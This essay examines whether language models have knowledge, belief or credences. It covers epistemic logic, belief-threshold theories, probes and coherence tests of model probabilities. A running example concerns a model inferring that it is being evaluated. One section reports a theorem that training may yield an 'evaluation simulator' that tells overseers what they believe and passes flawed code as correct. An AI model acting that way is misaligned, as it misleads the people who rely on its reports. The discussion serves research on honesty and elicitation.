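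Neither K nor K^b leads to a contradiction here. The agent does not know that ticket 1 loses, because it cannot rule out the world where ticket 1 wins. For each of the 1,000 tickets, it has K^0.999 that the ticket loses. The lower bound on the probability that all of them lose is 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0, which is also the actual probability.

David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 concerns an author who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is only about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.95, the author believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false. In the lottery, we can fairly easily say that nobody should flatly believe that a given ticket loses. That answer is much less attractive for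 the book, because the author has researched every claim, and without such beliefs she would believe very little. A language model that writes a long factual answer is in much the same position.

### Belief as high probability

The Lockean thesis says that it is rational to believe a proposition if its probability exceeds a threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) attributes the thesis to the philosopher Richard Foley and explains that the threshold must be above 1/2 so that it is more reasonable to believe a statement than its negation. The resulting beliefs lack properties that the classical theories of belief change require, most obviously closure under logical consequence, which the KD45 operator B has.

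Closure can fail even in the evaluation example. Before the model sees the prompt, real use has a probability of 0.80. There is also a 0.90 probability that the prompt looks artificial exactly when the conversation is an evaluation, which is true at w1 and w4. With a threshold of 0.75, the model believes both propositions. Together they imply that the prompt looks ordinary and the conversation is real use. The model does not believe this, because it is true only at w4, which has a probability of 0.72.

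A defender of the Lockean thesis can accept this result, because each belief is probable enough on its own and one can calculate the probability of any combination. However, the agent can then no longer use its beliefs freely as premises, which is much of what makes plain belief convenient. Raising the threshold to 1 restores closure and gives the KD45 logic of certainty, but then the agent believes hardly anything about the world outside its evidence.

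Hannes Leitgeb's reply, which he calls the Humean thesis, is that belief requires a probability that is stable as well as high. For a threshold r that is at least 1/2 and less than 1, an agent believes φ if and only if

P(φ | ψ) > r

for every ψ that has positive probability and is compatible with everything the agent believes. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, ψ must be compatible with the whole set of beliefs, and being compatible with φ alone is not enough. Because beliefs appear on both sides of the definition, it is a test for a complete belief set and does not determine one from the probabilities.

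The test is simple when there are finitely many worlds, all with positive weight. Let X be the set of worlds at which all the agent's beliefs are true. The most damaging information compatible with those beliefs rules out all but one world in X and none of the worlds outside it. For r = 1/2, the beliefs therefore pass the test if each world in X has more weight than all the worlds outside X combined.

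Before the prompt, w4 has a weight of 0.72, w1 has 0.18, w2 has 0.08 and w3 has 0.02. The sets {w4}, {w1, w4}, {w1, w2, w4} and the set of all four worlds pass the test, with probabilities 0.72, 0.90, 0.98 and 1. If the model uses one of these numbers as its threshold and believes everything at least that probable, its beliefs are closed under logical consequence. With 0.90, it believes exactly the propositions that are true at both w1 and w4. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) reports that Leitgeb proved such a connection in general, so his theory keeps the Lockean thesis but restricts the threshold. The paper also describes a stricter version, the stability rule, under which the agent believes as much as stability permits, which here means choosing {w4}.

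Requiring stability removes the lottery paradox. If the agent learned that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 had won, the probability that ticket 1 loses would fall from 0.999 to 1/2. "Ticket 1 loses" is therefore not stable, so the agent does not believe it.

But this result depends on how finely the worlds divide up the possibilities. If the only two worlds are "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", the second is much more probable than the first, and the agent believes that ticket 1 loses. The division matters even more for the preface. If there is one world for each possible number of errors, the author's strongest stable belief for r = 1/2 is that at most six of the 300 claims are false. If there is instead one world for each combination of true and false claims, she believes only one thing about her book, that at least one claim in it is true.

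The same thing can happen to a language model's belief that it is in an evaluation. After an artificial-looking prompt, w1 outweighs w2 by 9 to 4, so for r = 1/2 the theory allows the model to believe *test*. If we split w1 into three equally likely worlds, for evaluations in coding, medicine and law, each has weight 3, against 4 for real use. Learning that no evaluations in medicine or law were running would then lower the probability of an evaluation to 3/7, or about 0.43. So the theory no longer allows the model to believe *test*, even though its probability is still 0.69 before the model learns this. We cannot use a theory of this kind to work out what a model believes until we have decided which distinctions the model makes.

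Stability at one moment also doesn't determine how beliefs should change with new evidence, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes. Suppose that before the prompt, the model believes exactly what is true in both w1 and w4. It therefore believes that the prompt looks artificial exactly when the conversation is an evaluation. The prompt then turns out to look artificial, which is compatible with this belief but lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.69, still above 1/2. Now {w1} and {w1, w2} both pass the test. If the model adopts {w1, w2}, it satisfies Leitgeb's condition before and after the prompt but loses the belief. Only a further rule would require it to keep the belief.

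*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) goes further and rejects the idea that rational belief should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense. The example with three kinds of evaluation gives this some support. It seems reasonable to believe that a conversation is an evaluation while three kinds may be running, and to give up the belief on learning that two of them are not. Under Leitgeb's theory, an agent that distinguishes the three kinds could not have had the belief at all. The two theories differ on whether to favor beliefs that an agent can combine freely or beliefs that it can hold on ordinary evidence.

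### Knowing a value

Many questions are about a value, such as which disease a patient has, and Wang's logic has an operator for these as well as one for propositions. Despite the notation, K^θ φ means only that P(φ) ≥ θ, where θ can be any rational number from 0 to 1. The models contain probability measures but no accessibility relation, and the measure can vary freely from world to world, so K^θ is neither factive nor introspective.

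The new operator, Kv^η(t), is true if exactly one value of the term t has a probability of at least η. In Wang's example, an attacker tries to infer a sensitive fact about someone. If the possible values have probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, the operator is true for the attacker at η = 0.6 because only the first value meets the threshold, though that value could still be wrong.

The threshold η must be greater than 1/2 so that at most one value can reach it. With lower thresholds, reducing η could turn a true claim false. For example, if three values have probabilities of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, exactly one reaches 0.4 but two reach 0.35. Propositions do not have this problem, so the logic uses two ranges of thresholds. Wang proves that the axioms are sound and, with additional consistency rules, establishes a form of completeness for the language with these high thresholds.

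If P does not stand for the agent's degrees of belief, one value can have a high probability without the agent knowing which value it is. In the example with the input bit and the fair coin, splitting the sample space by the bit gives one value of the bit a probability of 1 at every world, but which value depends on the world. Kv^1(*bit*) is therefore true at all four worlds, and the observer knows that it is true without knowing what the bit is. To express that the observer knows the value with probability at least η, we need K^η(*bit* = d) for one particular d, so that the same value qualifies at every world the observer cannot rule out.

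## Which states of a learned model could count as knowledge or belief?

Formulas with K, P and K^b have truth values only in a structure, and in the evaluation example the modeller stipulated the worlds, the accessibility relation and the probabilities. For a real language model, something about the model itself has to determine at least the accessibility relation and the probabilities. The four main candidates are the information in the model's internal state, its answers, the confidence of those answers, and the representations inside the network that produce the answers.

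| Candidate | The model knows or believes φ if | Accessibility relation | Probabilities | Can φ be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | φ is true in every situation that leaves the model in its present state | Links situations with the same state | A prior conditioned on the state, if there is a prior | No |
| Answers | It affirms φ however one words the question | None | None | Yes |
| Confidence | Its possible answers favour "yes" strongly enough | None | Computed from the probabilities of the answers | Yes |
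| Representations | A structure inside the network stands for φ and guides its answers | None | None, unless the structure also encodes a degree of confidence | Yes |

Only the first candidate comes with worlds and a relation between them. The others give a yes-or-no result or a number for one proposition at a time, and these results may not fit together in any structure.

### Information in the internal state

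The textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi takes the first approach with its "interpreted systems". An interpreted system consists of a valuation and a set of runs, which are again complete possible histories of the agents' local states and their environment. A point is a run together with a time. The points serve as worlds, and one point is accessible from another if the agent has the same local state at both. So K φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.

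S5 then holds for any device, because "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation. Suppose a thermostat has two states, heating and idle, and in every run it heats exactly when the room is below 20 degrees. While it heats, it knows that the room is below 20 degrees. It does not know whether the room is below 10 degrees, and it knows that it does not know. Even a stone with a single state satisfies all the axioms, since it knows exactly the propositions true at every point. Satisfying S5 in this sense is therefore not evidence of intelligence or self-awareness.

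For a language model, the obvious local state is the context together with the parameters. One could also choose the activations, which are the numbers the network computes, at some stage of the computation. With the parameters fixed, the context determines the activations, but different contexts may produce the same activations. At later stages this can happen for more contexts, so the information cells can be larger and the model can know less. If the state is just the final list of next-token probabilities, the model knows only what all contexts that produce this list have in common. Each choice satisfies S5, so we cannot use the axioms to decide which one is right.

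The result also depends on which runs the system includes. Suppose that in every run, the training texts are accurate about capital cities. A model whose parameters could only have come from texts that name Paris as the capital of France then knows that Paris is the capital. If we add a run in which people wrote the same texts but were wrong about the capital, the model no longer knows this, although nothing about the model has changed.

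Because of this generality, a system can have knowledge that it cannot use. Suppose that the context contains an encrypted sentence and its key, that the sentence states that the conversation is an evaluation, and that such sentences are true in every run. Every point with this context is then an evaluation, so K *test* is true. But the model may be unable to decrypt the sentence, and it may respond just as it would to random characters. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife that we can learn from. According to the paper, it would be a mistake to think that the snow knows anything about wildlife, although the snow does count as knowing this in an interpreted system.

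In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed that a model may be unable to use information it was trained on. They fine-tuned language models on descriptions of invented chatbots, for example that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models to respond as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt, and checked whether the response was in German. When the training data repeated each description in the same words, accuracy across the tasks was about 0%. When paraphrases replaced only a tenth of the repetitions, accuracy rose above the 2% of an untrained baseline, although the training data stated the same facts. The models were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but any learned model could fail in this way.

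### Answers

In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues say that a model knows φ if it outputs "Yes" to every input that means "Is φ true?". The definition assumes that the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same answer. It is part of a formal account of situational awareness, which they give to show that such an account is possible. They do not claim that the account is particularly good.

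The definition is not factive, meaning that it does not require φ to be true, so it is closer to a definition of belief than of knowledge. If a model answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, it counts as knowing something false. A program that prints "Yes" to any input counts as knowing every proposition and its negation. Berglund and colleagues mention that one could also require consistency, which would exclude the program but not the model that is wrong about Sydney.

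Defining a model's beliefs by its answers does not guarantee the usual logic of belief. A model may answer "Yes" to φ and to "if φ, then ψ" but "No" to ψ, because these are separate inputs. Introspection can fail for the same reason, since "Do you believe φ?" is another input. Only measurement can settle whether a model's answers obey the laws of belief.

Requiring φ to be true would restore factivity. Berglund and colleagues add a similar condition where their account needs it. A situationally aware model must answer "Yes" to the question whether an input comes from training exactly when it does. They recognise that this is possible only where training and testing differ in ways the model could detect. If the contexts at w1 and w2 in the evaluation example are word for word the same, a model that always chooses the most probable token gives the same answer at both, so one of its answers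 to *test* must be wrong.

The word "every" also makes the definition very strict. If a single odd wording leads the model to answer "No", it doesn't count as knowing φ, and Berglund and colleagues accept that real models will make some mistakes of this kind. One could instead require "Yes" for 95% of the wordings. That percentage would measure how robust the answer is, which is different from how confident the model is in φ.

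### Five definitions from philosophy

Most philosophers hold that even a true belief may fall short of knowledge, since it may be a lucky guess. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models:

| Name | Philosophical definition | Condition on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | True belief, where beliefs must cohere | φ is true, and the model is confident of φ and of everything φ implies, but of nothing that implies ¬φ |
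| j-knowledge | Justified true belief | φ is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it, such as correct reasoning or a source in the training data |
| v-knowledge | True belief that results from intellectual virtue | φ is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth |
| p-knowledge | Belief that leads to correct predictions | The model probably has tb-knowledge of φ and of its relevant consequences |
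| g-knowledge | A basic state that we cannot analyse into belief and other parts | φ is in the model's "knowledge bank" |

The third definition responds to a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. In one version, John sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from him. His belief is true and justified, but he is right only by luck. K already excludes such cases, provided the structure contains a world that looks the same to John but has no sheep. His information does not rule out that world, so he does not know that there is a sheep. For a language model, we would need to know why it is confident, and how to test for this is an open question, according to Fierro and colleagues. They advise against the fifth definition because, to their knowledge, nobody has found a separate store of knowledge in these models, and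 if everything a model outputs counts as being in the bank, knowing is the same as asserting.

If the threshold for confidence is above 1/2, a model whose degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability automatically meets the coherence conditions of tb-knowledge, for the same reasons as with K^b. For such a model, tb-knowledge is therefore the same as confident true belief.

Fierro and colleagues apply the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answers that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model lacks tb-knowledge of the claim. But it has j-knowledge, because it gives a correct justification when prompted to explain step by step. It also has p-knowledge,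 because its answer that mammals do not lay eggs is true in most cases.

The first verdict is doubtful because it treats two separate answers as one belief in their conjunction, although the model may be much less confident of the conjunction than of either answer. Three claims that cannot all be true can each have a probability of 2/3, as in the lottery with three tickets, so the model's confidence is incoherent only if it averages more than 2/3 across the three claims. The contradiction also arises only if we read "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. It is ordinarily a generalisation that allows exceptions, and the model's step-by-step explanation describes platypuses as one.

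Fierro and colleagues also express the definitions in an extension of the modal logic S4, which has factivity and positive introspection but not negative introspection. The lack of negative introspection suits learned models, because without it an agent can mistake a false belief for knowledge.

Their formula for the closure of belief needs more care. Writing B⁺ φ for coherent belief, it is

B⁺ φ → ((φ → ψ) → B⁺ ψ).

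If → is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, φ → ψ is true whenever ψ is true, so a model with even one coherent belief φ would believe every truth. If φ were false, φ → ψ would be true for every ψ, and the model would believe everything. The definition in words avoids both results because it requires only that the model believe what follows logically from φ. The formula for p-knowledge requires B φ and P(B ψ | φ → ψ) > 0.95, where P is the probability that the model believes a consequence of φ, not the probability that the model gives to that consequence.

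The paper includes a survey of 105 people, about half of whom described themselves as philosophers and just over a third as computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. When asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Virtue was the most popular definition of knowledge among the philosophers and tied with justification for first among the computer scientists. Both definitions depend on how a belief arises, which cannot be determined from a model's answers alone. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

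### Confidence

To derive credences from a model's output, Hofweber and colleagues use the probabilities of its possible answers. Take the question "Is it the case that φ?" as the context. Let A be the total probability of all answers that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and let D be the total probability of all answers that dissent. The model's credence in φ is then

A / (A + D).

Suppose a model is asked whether the conversation is an evaluation, and it gives a probability of 0.36 to assent, 0.16 to dissent and 0.48 to other replies, such as declining to discuss the matter. Its credence in *test* is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The probability of assent alone would understate this credence, because it also depends on how often the model avoids the question. In practice, the formula can be approximated by counting only "yes" and "no".

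The formula yields a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues think only some models have beliefs for it to measure. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. I can imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if I believe it, my belief is defective because it is false. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are correct to the extent that they help it predict text, and a simple but false picture of the world might even help it predict better. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard, and so might a connection to cameras or a training set selected for its truth. Human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, a difficulty that Hofweber and colleagues leave open.

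The formula does not guarantee that the credences in φ and ¬φ add up to 1, because they come from two different questions. Hofweber and colleagues regard the requirement that they do as a norm for models trained for truthfulness, and they support it with an argument from accuracy. Inaccuracy can be measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a model gives 0.6 to both φ and ¬φ, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. With 0.5 for each, the score would be 0.50 either way, which is more accurate because it is lower. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate whichever propositions are true.

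If a model's credences obey these laws, some probability measure over the four worlds reproduces its credences in *test*, *artificial* and their combinations. We still need an accessibility relation, which we can borrow from interpreted systems by taking the context and the parameters as the local state. As long as nobody changes the program's settings, the output probabilities depend only on the context and the parameters. They are therefore the same throughout an information cell, so state-determined probability holds. This means that whenever P(φ) ≥ b is true, K^b φ is true as well. But this is again knowledge in the sense of information held, so the model may be unable to report its own credence or use it in reasoning.

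### Probabilities of words and probabilities of claims

The obvious objection to the formula is that a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, whereas a credence is a probability for a claim. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, both at Google Research, discuss this problem as part of a wider examination of the practice of ascribing credences to models. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims:

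- Researchers who ascribe credences to language models generally mean it literally. For example, they distinguish between a model that reports its own confidence honestly and one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person.
- It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain some of their abilities, such as finding their way around a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language.
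- Even if the models have credences, the current ways of measuring them may fail to track them, so most of the published ascriptions could be false.

Keeling and Street reject a "normalised bridge principle" that has the same form as the formula of Hofweber and colleagues. The principle leaves out answers such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" a probability of 0.12, it is unclear how to combine these probabilities into one number, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence.

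Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedged answers so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credences. They couldn't ask this if the hedges helped determine the credences. This is a good reason, but the exclusion can distort the result. Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.80, "yes" 0.19 and "no" 0.01. The formula gives a credence of 0.95, although most of the probability is on a much weaker answer. The formula is most reliable when hedged answers are rare.

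A second objection is that the formula can give a model two credences in the same claim, depending on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street note that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can lead to different probabilities, although they mean the same thing. We could average over wordings, but we would need a reason to think that the average is the model's credence.

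The probability of an answer also depends on how the model turns confidence into words. Suppose a model is 69% confident that it is in an evaluation. If it answers "yes" 69% of the time, the formula gives the right credence. If it always gives its best guess, it answers "yes" every time, and the formula gives a credence of 1. A user can produce a similar effect by changing the temperature T, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If the odds of "yes" over "no" are 9 to 4 at T = 1, the credence is 0.69. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 16 and the credence rises to 0.84, while at T = 2 they become 3 to 2 and it falls to 0.60.

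The same difficulty affects the method of asking a question a hundred times and counting the answers. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens without a cut-off. This would remove the distortion, but in their view we would still lack a positive reason to think the frequencies reveal a credence. A third method is to ask the model for a percentage. Since the program picks each token at random according to its probability, the model might have given a different percentage.

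### Representations inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of its answers. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. Keeling and Street report that probes do this better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. This does not show that the underlying state is a belief, because a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth of the statements. Even a state that resembles belief might not pair each proposition with a degree of confidence, as a credence does.

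A probe also does not show whether the model itself uses the information. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to language models an account of tacit knowledge that requires the model to use it. The account comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 was looking for something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge when a stored statement, such as a database entry, plays a part in producing its output. It merely conforms to a rule when its behaviour fits the rule, and many different rules may fit the same behaviour. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs in a set of pictures might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils.

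Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs must have meaning. For text, they do.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that concern the same fact must lead to their outputs through a common cause inside the system. For example, a single mechanism must be responsible for all the answers about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- **Syntactic structure:** these inputs must share an internal property that activates the common mechanism.

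Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. Budding proposes a weaker version of the condition. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and Budding argues that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

The second condition distinguishes systems that the answer-based definition treats alike. A program that stores a separate "Yes" for each of a thousand wordings of a question gives the same answers as a program that uses one mechanism for all of them. Changing one stored entry would change only one answer, while a single change to the shared mechanism should change all the answers about that fact and leave other answers alone.

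Budding's main evidence is an experiment of this kind by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the network's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the parameters there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated answers alone.

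A later replication by Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) weakens this evidence. They found that changes in other places worked about as well, so a successful change does not show that the fact was stored where the change was made. The paraphrases may still depend on a common mechanism, perhaps one spread over several layers. But a change might also add a new association that overrides the old one, which would tell us little about how the model represented the original fact. Budding describes the evidence as preliminary.

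Tacit knowledge is not factive either. After the change, the structure that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome can meet all three conditions as well as the earlier one did. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" because it is established in this literature, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge involves belief. In epistemic logic, tacit knowledge is closer to B than to K, because it can be false and it guides what the model does. It provides no accessibility relation, so the introspection axioms do not follow from it.

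### Training a model to report its beliefs

If a model has beliefs, we might hope to train it to report them. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means that the people asking cannot observe the answer themselves. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad kind of training cannot guarantee success.

One approach represents the world as a set of variables that influence one another, and the model's beliefs as its own probabilistic picture of the same variables. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of a variable. It is honest if it gives the most probable value according to that picture, given what the model observes. Honesty in this sense requires only a best guess, so a model that gives *test* a probability of 0.69 is honest if it answers "yes" every time, even though that answer hides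 its uncertainty.

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and human engineers reward answers they consider right. Training could produce an honest model, but it could also produce what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the engineers would believe. If the engineers are always right during training, a sufficiently well-informed honest model and the simulator give the same answers and so earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only later, for example on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice, where the honest model reports the flaw and the simulator calls the code correct.

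The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that it makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any one of the models that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the model can learn to predict these mistakes, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

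The main theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may be more likely to produce some of the optimal models than others, and whether they tend to produce the honest ones is an empirical question. The theorem also does not cover methods that use evidence about the model's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. They also make the problem easier than it really is by assuming that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the model is never wrong about what it observes.

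The proof assumes that the model has beliefs, so it cannot establish whether a real model has any. It does show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its beliefs even if it has them. Under Berglund and colleagues' definition, the simulator would count as having the engineers' beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their formula to "revealed" belief for a similar reason, since it does not work for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

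### Systems with worlds by design

Some systems are designed with explicit worlds, so nobody has to infer them. An agent architecture from 2026 combines epistemic logic with probability and keeps an exact symbolic state outside the language model. It is presented as a specification with proofs, without experiments. In the evaluation example, a system of this general kind could use a conventional program to store the four worlds and their weights. When the language model classifies the prompt as artificial, the program deletes w3 and w4 and rescales the remaining weights. To determine whether K φ is true, it checks φ at each remaining world. The laws of S5 and of probability then hold because the program computes K and P according to their definitions.

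These guarantees cover only the symbolic part. If the language model misclassifies an ordinary prompt as artificial, the program deletes the actual world. It then treats *artificial* as known although it is false, and no later deletion can correct the mistake. The whole system is factive only if the learned model translates text into symbols reliably. The symbolic state also represents only the distinctions that the designer included, and the language model may carry information that the symbolic state lacks.

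Modal Logic Neural Networks build possible worlds into a neural network. The network computes the truth of K φ at one world from the truth of φ at the worlds accessible from it. If the designer makes the accessibility relation an equivalence relation, K obeys the logic S5. If the network learns the relation in training, one can check whether it is reflexive or transitive. An ordinary language model has no such relation to check, so the best available test is to compare its answers and credences with the laws that knowledge, belief and probability ought to obey.

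## Do the answers of language models obey the laws of knowledge and probability?

Each law of probability rules out certain combinations of answers. Researchers can therefore test a model by asking it several related questions and comparing the replies, without knowing which replies are true. In the evaluation example, the weights of the four worlds before the prompt arrives determine what a coherent agent would answer:

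| Law | Coherent answers in the example |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 | *test* 0.20, ¬*test* 0.80 |
| A conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts | *test* ∧ *artificial* 0.18, *test* 0.20, *artificial* 0.26 |
| Equivalent claims have the same probability | "This is an evaluation" 0.20, "It is true that this is an evaluation" 0.20 |
| The probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by the probability of the case | *test*: 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03 = 0.20 |

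A theorem by Bruno de Finetti covers all such tests at once. It treats the probability of a claim as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to φ and 0.6 to ¬φ. A bettor who buys both bets at these prices pays 1.20 and gets back exactly 1, losing 0.20 whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a list of probabilities allows such a guaranteed loss if and only if no probability measure fits the whole list. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes scoring language models by the largest guaranteed loss per unit staked. The model in this example scores 0.10, and a model with coherent answers scores 0.

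The score can detect incoherence that simpler checks miss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of three claims that exclude one another. The probabilities of any two add up to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three add up to 1.2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. The score does not measure accuracy, so a model that was always 99.9% sure it was being evaluated and 0.1% sure it was not would pass.

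### Negations, conjunctions and paraphrases

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments were often incoherent, deviating from the laws of probability in much the same ways as people's do. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven models on uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They accompanied each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version.

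The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. When it was asked directly for percentages, its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases. It gave the more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 66% of cases, and the more general version a higher one in 74%. Not all the remaining cases are violations, because Freedman and Toni also counted ties as failures, reasoning that the versions always differ by something with a probability above zero. That is reasonable for exact credences, but the law allows equality, and a model that answers in round percentages can produce ties without being incoherent.

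The results also depend on how one measures confidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three methods on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They asked the model for a percentage, they compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" when judging an answer, and they sampled 16 answers to a question and counted how many agreed. With the first two methods, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, it often rated each of them as almost certain. The scores for all the answers to a question should add up to 1, but their total differed from 1 by about 5 on average with stated percentages and by about 4 with "True" and "False".

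Extreme scores can also hide incoherence. If a model is almost certain of everything, a conjunction and its parts all get a probability near 1, so the scores look coherent because 1 × 1 = 1. Measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agree gave a wider range of scores and more apparent violations. One test compared two-step questions, such as "When was the capital of Australia founded?", with the second step alone, "When was Canberra founded?" Matta and colleagues assume that a coherent model must be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. The model broke this rule in 31% of cases when confidence was measured by sampling.

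The assumption holds only if the model knows the answer to the first step. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital, and knows when Sydney was founded but not when Canberra was. It will be more confident about when the capital was founded than about when Canberra was founded, and its credences will be coherent. Some of the 31% may therefore come from false beliefs. The same objection applies to the paper's conjunction test, in which confidence in the whole answer should equal the product of the confidences in the two steps.

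The paraphrase test avoids this problem because two wordings of one question have the same answer whatever the model believes. Across 1,500 facts, rewording the question changed the sampling measure by 0.16 on average. Asking a smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, to think step by step reduced its average error on the conjunction test from 0.24 to 0.14 but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording.

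### The law of total probability

The most recent test uses models from 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked the last law in the table above, called the law of total probability, in situations where the model had to infer something hidden from records in the prompt. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives the sources' track records. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with a probability of 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

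0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared the model's direct answer with the figure its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

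A gap can arise because the answers vary with the wording or because they disagree in the same way under every wording. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
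| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large discrepancies.)

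GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scattered around coherent values, so averaging over several wordings would help, whereas much of Gemini's incoherence remained however Potash worded the question. The gap that persisted across wordings was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The sample had only 95 items, and the margins of error are wide. For Opus, the data are compatible with a persistent gap of up to 0.14.

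The models' answers came very close to obeying the simpler law about negations. When Potash added up the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives, the typical total was within 0.02 of 1 for every model. This is far better than GPT-4o did in 2025, although Potash's prompts supplied the relevant evidence and Freedman and Toni's did not. The gaps were also close to zero on simple items that stated every number. They were largest when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was described only in words such as "almost always". Haiku's average gap on these items reached 0.80.

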